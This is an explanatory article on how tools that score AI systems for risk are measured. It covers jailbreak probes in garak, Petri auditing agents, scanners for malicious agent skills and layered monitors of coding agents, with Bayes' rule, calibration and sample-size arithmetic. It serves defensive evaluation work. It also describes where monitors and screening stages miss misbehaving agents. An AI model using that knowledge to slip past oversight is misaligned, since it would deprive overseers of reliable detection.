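# Calibration and Base Rates in Automated Risk Scoring of AI Systems

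## Tools that score AI systems for risk, and how their accuracy is measured

Automated risk scoring uses software to examine an AI model, an agent built on a model, or an add-on for an agent, and to give it a number, grade or label for how dangerous it is. How useful a score is depends on the tool's calibration and the base rate. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a tool states match how often it is right. The base rate is the share of scanned cases that actually have the fault the tool is checking for.

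A typical example comes from ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what an AI agent can do. On the page for *Skill Scorer*, a skill that reviews other skills, a scanner made by NVIDIA reports that the skill's trigger phrases are so broad that an agent might start it when the user wanted something else. The finding is graded "High" with "95% confidence". The registry's own overview of the skill reports no hidden execution and no access to credentials. On VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, all 63 engines rated it clean. A team deciding whether to install the skill, read its files first, or drop it would need to know whether the 95% is the probability that the phrases are broad, that broad phrases will cause trouble, or that the skill is dangerous. The figure also means little until someone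 has checked whether findings marked 95% are true about 95% of the time.

### Four families of tool

Some tools attack a model with prompts, some use an AI agent to question it, some scan a component's files before anyone runs them, and some monitor an agent as it works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly divides the company's measurements into static tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, while file scanners come from software security. Each type of tool needs its own ground truth, which is the real state of a case as established independently of the tool.

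NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is an open-source prompt-attack scanner that can test anything from a bare language model to a finished application. More than 190 "probes" send prompts designed to make the system fail, such as jailbreaks, which try to bypass a model's safety rules. The tool collects five replies per prompt by default, and a "detector" scores each reply from 0.0 to 1.0. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, and the user gets a failure rate for each probe. Ground truth is whether a reply really shows the failure, which a person can usually settle by reading it. However, the labels in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* come from a mix of people and language models, so detectors are checked partly against automated judgments. Even a correct failure rate describes only the prompts that the probe sent, and ordinary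 users may trigger the same failure far more or far less often.

Auditing agents test a model by holding whole conversations with it. The best documented is Petri, which Anthropic developed and then handed to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the person running the audit supplies a target model and a "seed", a short description of a scenario. In one seed, the auditor model plays a person at the start of a manic episode who wants support for reckless plans. The auditor writes the user's messages, fabricates the results of any tools the target calls, and can roll the conversation back to try a softer approach. By default, the audit runs for up to 30 turns. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's behaviour, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions.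 Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives a typical result for the manic-episode seed: 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being tested. Some dimensions grade the audit itself, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to read those first, because the scores from a botched audit are noise.

Human readers can settle whether an audit transcript contains a behaviour, but it is much harder to know whether the model has that tendency outside the test. The surest way to know is to have planted the tendency in the model. Ground truth is easier to establish for tasks whose completion can be checked. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave models that read images a task description and the final screenshot from an agent that operates a desktop computer. Each model judged whether the task was done and gave a probability, and they compared its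 answer with the benchmark's own success check.

Component scanners read the files of models, agent skills and tool servers. Some model file formats can execute code when loaded, and tool servers give an agent access to outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* matches files against known bad patterns, traces how data moves through the code and, optionally, has a language model interpret the instructions. Cisco also has a scanner for tool servers. The output is a list of findings with severities. Ground truth is whether the component is really malicious or vulnerable, which researchers determine in different ways. *MalSkillBench* (2026) verifies its malicious skills by running them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) relies on two reviewers and computes precision only over the skills on which they agree, which probably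 excludes the hardest cases. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* sorts findings into three classes: malicious, wrongly flagged, and present but legitimate. A scanner gets a much better score if findings in the third class count as correct detections rather than false alarms.

Monitors review the commands, tool calls and sometimes the written reasoning from an agent's run. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviewed the company's coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed five layers, from bottom to top: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. Ground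 truth is what the agent did and whether anyone had authorised it. Nobody has a complete list of the bad runs in real traffic, so OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and separately audits current traffic.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Sooner or later most of these scores turn into a yes or a no. A tool raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold, and the threshold is a setting that somebody chose. Cisco, for instance, offers strict, balanced and permissive presets, and lets a team block a software build on findings of high severity. Once the threshold stands, every case falls into one of four cells. Suppose a scanner examines 100 skills, 10 of them faulty, and flags 17:

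| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The columns give two rates. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of faulty skills that the tool flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound skills that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). The top row gives precision, the share of flagged skills that are faulty (8 of 17, or 47%).

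In this batch, only 47% of the scanner's flags are correct, even though its false-positive rate is 10%. That rate is the share of sound skills that get flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise the 80% detection rate and the 10% false-positive rate, but a team assessing a flagged skill needs the 47%, which is the scanner's precision. That figure applies only to this batch, because precision drops as faults become rarer.

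Single summary figures hide some of this. The scanner's overall accuracy is 89%, because it is right about 8 faulty and 81 sound skills, but a tool that never flagged anything would reach 90%. garak ranks its detectors by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the table, this gives 0.59, which is "Moderate" on garak's scale. F1 does not reward a tool for flagging nothing, but it includes precision, so it changes with the share of faulty cases the testers included in their test set.

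### Likelihood, severity and confidence

The table treats every fault as equally bad, which no team would do in practice. Likelihood is the chance that a fault exists, and severity is how much harm it would do if it did. Confidence is the likelihood a tool reports, which can be wrong or can refer to something narrower than the reader assumes. In the Skill Scorer case, the scanner may be right that the trigger phrases are broad even though the skill is harmless.

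Risk is often scored as likelihood multiplied by severity, but the product doesn't show the two values separately. A 90% chance of a harm of size 10 scores 9, and so does a 9% chance of a harm of size 100. The sensible response to the first is to repair the fault, whereas the second calls for someone to investigate whether the risk is real.

Adding up points has a similar effect. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the scanner behind the Skill Scorer finding, had this published rule in May 2026: 50 points for a critical issue, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, multiplied by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. Up to 20 means "SAFE", up to 50 "CAUTION", and anything above that "DO NOT INSTALL". Before the multiplier, one match with a known malware signature comes to 50. So do ten software dependencies without a fixed version number. Confidence has no place in the rule,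 so a high-severity finding at 55% would add the same 25 points as one at 99%. (The sample report in the same document shows 78 for a skill with a script and two high findings; the rule as printed gives 65.)

Other displays don't make clear what a number measures. In skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026), a finding labeled "MEDIUM" contains the words "high risk: 0.80" and sits under an overall rating of "CRITICAL". In ClawHub's sample output for a single skill, one scanner returns "isSafe: true" and another returns a score of 31 with "CAUTION". These two results need not contradict each other, because the scanners may measure different things.

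ClawHub's *Security Audits* more carefully separates "risk level" from "audit status". The risk level describes how much power a release has if someone uses it as intended, which the registry calls blast radius, while the audit status tells the user how to react. A legitimate skill that publishes content may therefore carry medium risk and the status "Review". The scheme gives less information about likelihood, and the registry hides low-confidence findings from its public summary.

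### Calibration and discrimination

Where a tool does state a probability, there are two separate things to check. A score is calibrated if, among all the findings it rates at 80%, about 80% are true. It discriminates well if it ranks faulty cases above sound ones, whatever its values mean as probabilities. Ten skills, two of them faulty, are enough to show that a score can do one without the other:

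| Skills | Stated probability of a fault | Really faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.95 | 2 of 2 |
| C, D, E, F | 0.85 | 0 of 4 |
| G, H, I, J | 0.75 | 0 of 4 |

The ranking is perfect, since the two faulty skills have the highest scores and a threshold of 0.9 would separate them from the rest without error. But the scores are very inaccurate as probabilities. Eight skills have a stated risk of 75% or 85%, and none of them is faulty. A team that treated 0.85 as the true probability of a fault would reject four sound skills.

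The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered from a level at which the tool flags nothing. With a good score, sensitivity becomes high while the false-positive rate is still low. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the ten skills and would be 0.5 for random scores. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every probability in the table would leave the area unchanged.

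For calibration, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, use the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the cases into $B$ bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average statement with what really happened there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert f_i - c_i \rvert$$

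Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_i$ the number in bin $i$, $f_i$ the share of those that are really faulty and $c_i$ their average stated probability. A score of zero is perfect. For the ten skills, the three occupied bins are off by 0.05, 0.85 and 0.75, and the weighted average is 0.65. The overconfidence gap is the average stated probability minus the true share, so it also shows the direction of the error. Here it is 0.83 − 0.20 = 0.63, which means the tool overstates the risk.

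The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a faulty case and 0 for a sound one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The scanner's Brier score on the ten skills is 0.51, where lower is better. A scanner that assigned 0.20 to every skill would have a calibration error of zero, because 20% of the skills are faulty. Its ROC area would be 0.5, because it would rank no skill above another. Its Brier score would be 0.16, far better than that of the first scanner, which ranks the skills perfectly.

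One of the confidence estimates that Siddiq and colleagues use gives the same score to every program a model writes for a task. The model writes 20 programs, and each gets the share of the 20 that pass the security tests. The estimate is therefore perfectly calibrated for that task but useless for identifying which programs are insecure. Siddiq and colleagues also point out that the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. Sumyk and Kosovan still use it to measure calibration, a common practice that leaves some doubt about why one auditor scores worse than another. Reporting ECE and ROC area side by side would remove most of that doubt.

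Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If a score ranks cases well, an analyst can keep the order and change the values, so that 0.85 in the table becomes something near zero. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are standard methods for this. If a score gives every case the same value, changing that value won't separate the risky cases from the safe ones. To work out the new values, the analyst needs cases whose true state is already known.

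## What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Cases whose true state is known usually come from test sets, and people who build test sets include plenty of faults because three or four would be too few to measure detection. A public registry might hold one faulty component in a thousand. The same scanner can run on both, but a flag in the registry is far less likely to indicate a real fault.

Precision depends on three quantities: the base rate $\pi$, the sensitivity $s$ and the false-positive rate $f$. Of everything the tool scans, a fraction $\pi s$ is faulty and gets a flag, and a fraction $(1-\pi)f$ is sound and gets a flag anyway. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule in the form that matters here:

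$$p = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If a scanner with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% checked 100,000 components, 100 of them faulty, it would flag 90 of the faulty ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 2,088 flags would be right, a precision of 4.3%. On a test set where 20% of the components are faulty, the same scanner would have a precision of 92%, and its vendor could publish that figure in good faith.

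| Base rate | True flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 1,600 | 92% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

The number of false flags barely moves from row to row, while the number of true ones collapses. The rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't:

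$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

A flag from this scanner multiplies the odds of a fault by 90/2, or 45, wherever the scanner runs. In the test set, the odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 45 to 4. In the registry, where faults are much rarer, they start at 1 to 999 and end at about 1 to 22.

Catching more faults barely raises precision at this base rate. A scanner that missed nothing would still have a precision of only 4.8%. Halving the false-positive rate to 1% instead would raise precision to 8.3%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be right. The absence of a flag is fairly informative, though. Of the 97,912 components that the scanner passes, 10 are faulty, or about one in 9,800, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan.

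### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The classic statement of the problem comes from intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Such a site might log 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day and used two in the calculation. From an earlier study of break-ins on SunOS systems, he estimated that an average intrusion affects 10 records. Intrusions would therefore account for 20 of the million daily records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

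In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed that one security officer, probably with other duties, would answer the alarms and could tolerate about half of them being false. He thought even that was generous, based on research on operators in power stations and paper mills.

Bayes' rule then gives the false-positive rate the detector needs. If it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, 58% are real. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector misses nothing. Axelsson grouped the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so that rate produces 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones.

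The false-positive rate is the limiting factor because it is multiplied by 0.99998 in the formula, while sensitivity is multiplied by the base rate of 0.00002. Raising sensitivity from 70% to its maximum of 100% adds only eight percentage points of precision. Nearly all the improvement therefore has to come from raising fewer false alarms, and Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited more by its ability to suppress them than by its ability to recognise attacks.

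The two versions differ on whether any detector could do so well. In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even systems built on fixed rules about forbidden behaviour could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the attacks. By 2000 he had plotted published test results against that target. Detectors that flag whatever is statistically unusual had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, but a few systems came close, including the best performer in an evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military research agency. That evaluation is weak evidence that detectors can come close to the target. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, complained that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their test data, and Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic had been too similar in training and testing. Erbacher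 (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate would be.

Several of the assumptions are open to dispute. The attack numbers are guesses, as Axelsson admitted. With one intrusion a day instead of two, the 66% falls to 50%.

The unit of counting makes a bigger difference. Suppose the site scored each user's whole day instead of each group of ten records. With 24 users, two of whose accounts are under attack, the base rate is 8%. A detector that caught every attack could then have a false-positive rate of 4.5% and still raise only one false alarm a day alongside two real ones, for the same 66% precision. So the false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 looks strict partly because the day is divided into 100,000 pieces. The ratio of false alarms to real intrusions doesn't depend on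 the unit. Axelsson ultimately advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to catch.

Anyone who monitors AI agents must choose whether to score single commands, sessions or whole deployments. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 64% of harmless 50-command sessions at least once. A team that mistakes the 2% for a rate per session will have far too few people to review the flags.

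But alarms are seldom independent. A backup script that looks like data theft will set off the same alarm every night, and an officer who has looked into it once can write a rule to ignore it. A hundred alarms with one cause take much less work than a hundred with separate causes. Axelsson's calculation counts every alarm separately, so it probably overstates the work at a site where alarms repeat. Clustering can also cause problems, because one harmless update to a popular software library might trip a scanner on a thousand agent skills in a morning, and an average daily rate would not show that.

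### Why precision and calibration do not travel

Measurements of how precision changes between settings are scarce because people who use a detector seldom know which of its flags are false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) examines a detector whose flags could be checked. The detector, which is unrelated to AI or security, looks for releases of important US economic news by scanning S&P 500 futures prices for sudden jumps. It flags a time window if the price moves by more than a set amount within two minutes. Official publication dates then show which flagged windows contained an announcement.

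They ran the detector on three pools of candidate windows:

| Pool | Windows | Base rate | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 0.910 |
| Business days 6–16 (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 0.183 |

The detector's average precision on the Federal Reserve dates and the first Fridays was 0.955. Assuming the same precision for the inflation pool would have been a large overestimate, since the measured value there was 0.183. Bayes' rule gave 0.177.

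The detector also had a serious bug. A missing scaling factor in its threshold made it fire on about 36% of ordinary windows. The Federal Reserve calendar contains no ordinary windows, so the bug caused no false positives there and the detector looked flawless. A test set made up almost entirely of faults has too few ordinary windows to measure false positives reliably.

Huang and colleagues calculated the 0.177 using the inflation pool's own base rate and sensitivity, so it was not a blind forecast. A stricter test would take both error rates from the first-Friday pool, where the published counts imply a sensitivity of 68% and a false-positive rate of 31%. With the inflation pool's base rate, these give a precision of about 0.21, which is still a good prediction. This test still requires knowing the base rate. Error rates carry over between pools better than precision does, but they can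 also change. The detector caught 90% of the Federal Reserve statements but only about two thirds of the other announcements.

A stated probability depends on the pool in the same way. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, point out that a classifier's probabilities rest on the base rates in its training data and are not valid where the real ones differ. If the new base rate is known, the repair is short. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use it for medical scores. For a probability $q$ that is calibrated at base rate $\pi$, the matching probability $q'$ at base rate $\pi'$ satisfies

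$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a tool is perfectly calibrated on a test set with 20% faults, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a component is faulty. The odds before scoring were 1 to 4, so the evidence from the component multiplied them by 36. In a registry with a base rate of 0.1%, the same evidence turns odds of 1 to 999 into 36 to 999, a probability of about 3.5%. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.4%, and 0.99 becomes 28%. A component would need a score of 0.996 to have a 50% chance of being faulty in the registry. The conversion doesn't change the order of the scores, so the area under the ROC curve would be the same in both places and wouldn't show that the probabilities were wrong.

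The formula assumes that faulty cases look the same in both settings, as do sound cases, and that only their proportions differ. Flores and colleagues argue that this holds in many clinical settings, where a disease produces much the same signs however common it is. The assumption is less safe for malicious skills, because testers may plant cruder faults than attackers write, and attackers can change their methods once a scanner starts catching them.

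In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that changing the mix of classes had only small effects. They studied models that choose among listed options and give each a probability, and they resampled five public text datasets to change how common each class was. Under 50 moderate changes, the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, grew significantly more than that of a conventionally trained classifier on only one dataset, where the difference was 1.7 percentage points. They concluded that the shift mattered less than the calibration error the models already had. But they drew the new class frequencies at random around the old ones, and a typical draw is much milder than a fall from 20% to 0.1%. The result is therefore reassuring about ordinary drift but has little bearing on rare faults.

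Iqbal and colleagues also tried a correction that estimates the new mix from unlabelled cases. It reduced Jev's error by 2.7 and 1.8 points on the two datasets where that error was largest, but recalibration on labelled cases reduced it far more. When faults are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate $f$ can ruin such an estimate. In the running example, the scanner flags 2.088% of the registry. Subtracting the 2% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between 90% and 2% gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. If the true false-positive rate were 1.9%, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of 0.21%, and if it were 2.1%, the estimate would be negative.

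### When a check pays

Low precision doesn't make a scanner worthless. If a check costs $c$ and finding a real fault averts a loss $L$, then checking a flag pays whenever

$$pL > c$$

At a precision of 4.3%, checking a flag is worthwhile when the averted loss $L$ is more than about 23 times the cost of the check. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $50 per flag and catching a malicious component saves $5,000 on average. Reviewing all 2,088 flags then costs $104,400 and averts $450,000 of losses. If catching one saved only $1,000, the same work would lose money. $L$ has to be the loss that the check prevents, which may be much less than the worst the fault could do, because a reviewer can miss the fault and perhaps nobody would have installed the component anyway.

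This follows from a general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that a classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. Under this rule, if the tool's scores are calibrated, the team should check every component whose probability of a fault is above $c/L$, which is 1% with the prices above. This 1% is the probability in the registry, and it corresponds to a score of about 0.72 on the scale of a test set with 20% faults. Setting the threshold by the average precision of all flags would be a mistake, because the flags just above the threshold are the least likely to be right.

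Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used this reasoning to criticize Axelsson's approach. They rejected any fixed "required level" of false alarms and held that a detector's worth depends on its ROC curve, the base rate and the relative cost of the two kinds of error. In their main example, failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. For a detector modelled on one from the DARPA evaluation, the best policy is then to respond to alarms when the base rate is between about 7 in 100 million and 7 in 1,000, ignore them when it is lower, and treat every session as an intrusion when it is higher.

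The DARPA data had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. At that base rate, expected cost was lowest with the detector set to a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the precision at that setting is about 24%, so about three in four alarms would be false. Even so, the expected cost per session is less than a third of what it would be with no detector and no response. Axelsson's officer might well be ignoring alarms if that many were false, and the cost model doesn't account for that.

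### A limited alert budget, and the option of waiting

The rule $pL > c$ assumes that the team can check every flag worth checking. Most teams have an alert budget, a fixed number of cases they can examine. Suppose reviewers can manage 200 of the 2,088 flags. If they pick at random, they will find eight or nine faults. Now suppose the scanner's scores are useful, and raising the threshold lowers sensitivity to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The scanner then raises 150 flags, of which 50 are real, and the reviewers can check them all. The scanner misses half of the faults, but the reviewers find about six times as many as they would by picking at random from the original flags.

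When reviewing hours are limited, the team should rank cases by expected loss averted per hour of checking and work down the list until the hours run out. Each check then costs the reviewer's pay plus whatever loss the same hour might have averted on a better lead. When choosing a tool, the team should look only at the left-hand end of the ROC curve, where there are very few false positives, because two scanners with the same area under the whole curve can differ greatly there.

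A team can also wait for more evidence before acting if the system keeps running. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, studied this for alarms about a computer's users, few of whom are hackers. Acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Their waiting-time policies set how long to wait after an alarm before acting. They derived the optimal wait using dynamic programming, which finds the best action now by accounting for later decisions.

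Waiting for one more session can settle most of the doubt about a flag. Suppose the scanner in the running example becomes a monitor that scores an agent's sessions with the same error rates, and one agent in a thousand is misbehaving. After one flag, the probability that the agent is misbehaving is 4.3%. If the errors are independent, a second flag in the next session raises it to 67%, while a session without a flag lowers it to about 0.5%. But a misbehaving agent can do harm in the meantime, which might be negligible if it sorts mail and enormous if it can move money.

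The optimal policy is hard to implement in many situations, so Ögüt and colleagues also derived a simpler "myopic" one. In their simulations it behaved much like the optimal policy and outperformed common rules, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a set number of alarms. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) compared waiting with changing the detector's settings as the situation develops, and found that changing them cut costs significantly. Later work has kept the basic structure. Hammar (2022), for example, treats intrusion prevention as a problem of deciding when to stop and act, using Bayes' rule to update the probability of an attack after each observation.

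Waiting and rescanning a skill's static files adds no evidence if the scanner's rules are fixed, because the same code will get the same flag. More evidence has to come from a different test.

### Adding a second stage

In two-stage screening, a second test examines only the cases the first has flagged, and a person reviews a case only if both tests flag it. Ulvila and Gaffney show that if the two tests are independent, their rates multiply. If the second test has the same 90% sensitivity and 2% false-positive rate as the scanner, it keeps 81 of the 90 true flags and about 40 of the 1,998 false ones. Precision rises from 4.3% to 67%, and the number of cases to review falls from 2,088 to 121, but the combined system misses 19 faults instead of 10.

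Accepting a flag from either test is sometimes better than requiring both. It raises sensitivity to 99%, but the tests then produce nearly 4,000 false flags across the registry, and precision falls to 2.4%. Ulvila and Gaffney still found this looser rule better at the DARPA base rate when a miss was 500 times as costly as a false alarm. Under it, two identical, independent detectors had less than a third of the expected cost of one. Requiring both flags was better only at base rates below about 2.5 in a million.

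All of these gains depend on the two detectors being independent, which Ulvila and Gaffney thought plausible when the detectors use completely different methods. Two scanners of AI components may well not be independent. For example, a skill that teaches penetration testing is full of commands that look like an attack to both a pattern matcher and a language model. If the pattern matcher wrongly flags such a skill, the language model is more likely than usual to flag it too.

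What matters is how the second stage performs on the cases that have already passed through the first. Let $s_2$ be the share of true flags that it keeps and $f_2$ the share of false flags that it keeps. It multiplies the odds of a fault by $s_2/f_2$. With $s_2$ held at 90%, the results for the registry are:

| Share of false flags that the second stage keeps | False flags left | Final precision |
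|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 40 | 67% |
| 10% | 200 | 29% |
| 50% | 999 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 1,798 | 4.3% |

In the last row, the second stage has no value because it discards true and false flags in equal proportion, which leaves precision unchanged and lets nine more faults through. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two stages' verdicts on sound components raises the share of false flags that the second stage keeps from 2% to about 12%, and lowers precision from 67% to 26%.

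Correlation between the stages is less of a problem on faulty components. The first stage probably catches the more obvious faults, so the second may keep more than 90% of them, which would save at most the nine it would otherwise have dropped. A second stage improves precision more if it uses different evidence from the first, even if its error rates on a general test set are somewhat worse. For example, after a scanner has read a component's text, the second stage could run the component in isolation. General error rates can't show how much the second stage will help. To find out, a team has to run it on components that the first stage flagged but that an independent check found to be sound.

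## How many checked cases it takes to validate a score

Validating a scanner's score requires components whose true state reviewers have established, and they can check only a limited number. A mistake that a scanner makes once in 10,000 cases usually won't appear in a test of 1,000, so a clean result on a small test does little to distinguish an excellent scanner from a mediocre one.

### When a test produces no false alarms

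Suppose a scanner examines $n$ sound components and flags none of them. If its true false-positive rate is $f$ and the cases are independent, the probability of that clean result is $(1-f)^n$. Any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely is ruled out at 95% confidence. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

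Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials with more than 30 participants, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Finding no false positives among 300 sound components therefore shows only that the false-positive rate is below 1%. In the registry example, the rate had to be about 0.09% for half the flags to be right, and showing a rate that low takes about 3,300 sound cases with no false positives. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such cases, and showing that a score meets Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

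A good scanner can fail this test by bad luck. If its true false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 limit, it still has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30,000 cases. One false alarm increases the upper limit on the rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If the tester plans for 47,500 cases and allows one false alarm, the same scanner's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%.

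To run the test, reviewers only have to read the components the scanner flags and count the false flags, rather than read all 30,000 components. If faults are rare, almost every component in a random sample from the registry is sound, so the tester knows the number of sound components to within a fraction of a percent. With a base rate of 0.1%, a scanner good enough to pass would raise about 30 flags.

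The checked cases have to be independent, because a thousand near-identical copies of one skill provide about as much evidence as a single case. The result also depends on the reviewers, since a reviewer who accepts every doubtful flag as real will record no false alarms.

### When only a few faults are known

The same argument gives a lower limit for sensitivity. If a scanner catches all $k$ known faults, that limit, $s$, satisfies $s^k = 0.05$ at 95% confidence.

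| Known faults, all caught | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Faulty components take far more work to find than sound ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, a tester has to read about 29,000 randomly chosen components to find 29 faults. Using the scanner to choose which components to read would leave out the faults it misses.

A few confirmed defects can be enough to show that a tool is bad. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and had people review full transcripts. In one batch the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automated quality gate had caught none. By the rule of three, the gate's sensitivity was at most 13%. In another batch it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6.3% to 54.7%. Even catching all nine would have shown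 only that its sensitivity was above 72%.

The LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use the judge's output. It marked a conversation as failed only if the agent broke down or a fixed test failed, so a better judge would not have prevented the gate's failure. A measured sensitivity describes the whole chain from detection to alarm.

### Checking a whole scale of probabilities

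Checking calibration across the whole score range takes many more cases than measuring error rates at one threshold. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) calculates how many are needed for a model that answers questions and states its confidence in each answer.

The result depends on three quantities. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of answers that are wrong, and $m$ is the number of cases with known answers. The third is a smoothness term, $L$, which limits how fast the calibration gap can change along the scale. The gap is the true accuracy at a stated confidence minus that confidence. If $L$ is 1, the gaps at confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 can differ by at most 0.1. Apart from constants, the typical error in estimating the expected calibration error (ECE) is then

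$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

The cube root comes from the choice of bins. With $B$ bins, the gap can vary by up to $L/B$ inside each one, and averaging hides that variation. Each bin holds about $m/B$ cases, so chance moves its measured gap by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. Adding bins reduces the first error but increases the second. The two are equal when $B = (L^2 m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, and each then equals the expression above. The noise does not average out across bins, because ECE adds up absolute values. Wang also proves that no other method can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

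To estimate ECE to within $\delta$, a tester needs roughly $L\varepsilon/\delta^3$ labelled cases. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the number of cases needed by eight, compared with four for estimating accuracy.

Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit. The formula gives this result only if the tolerance shrinks along with the error rate, as these figures for $L = 1$ show:

| Error rate | Labels for a tolerance of 0.02 | Labels for a tolerance of half the error rate |
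|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,500 | 800 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 8,000,000 |

A fixed tolerance makes better models easier to audit, but it makes little sense for rare events. Two percentage points is a modest error for a model that is wrong 10% of the time, but it is twenty times the error rate of a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time. Similarly, a scanner that gave every component in the registry a 2% chance of a fault would pass a two-point test while overstating the risk twentyfold.

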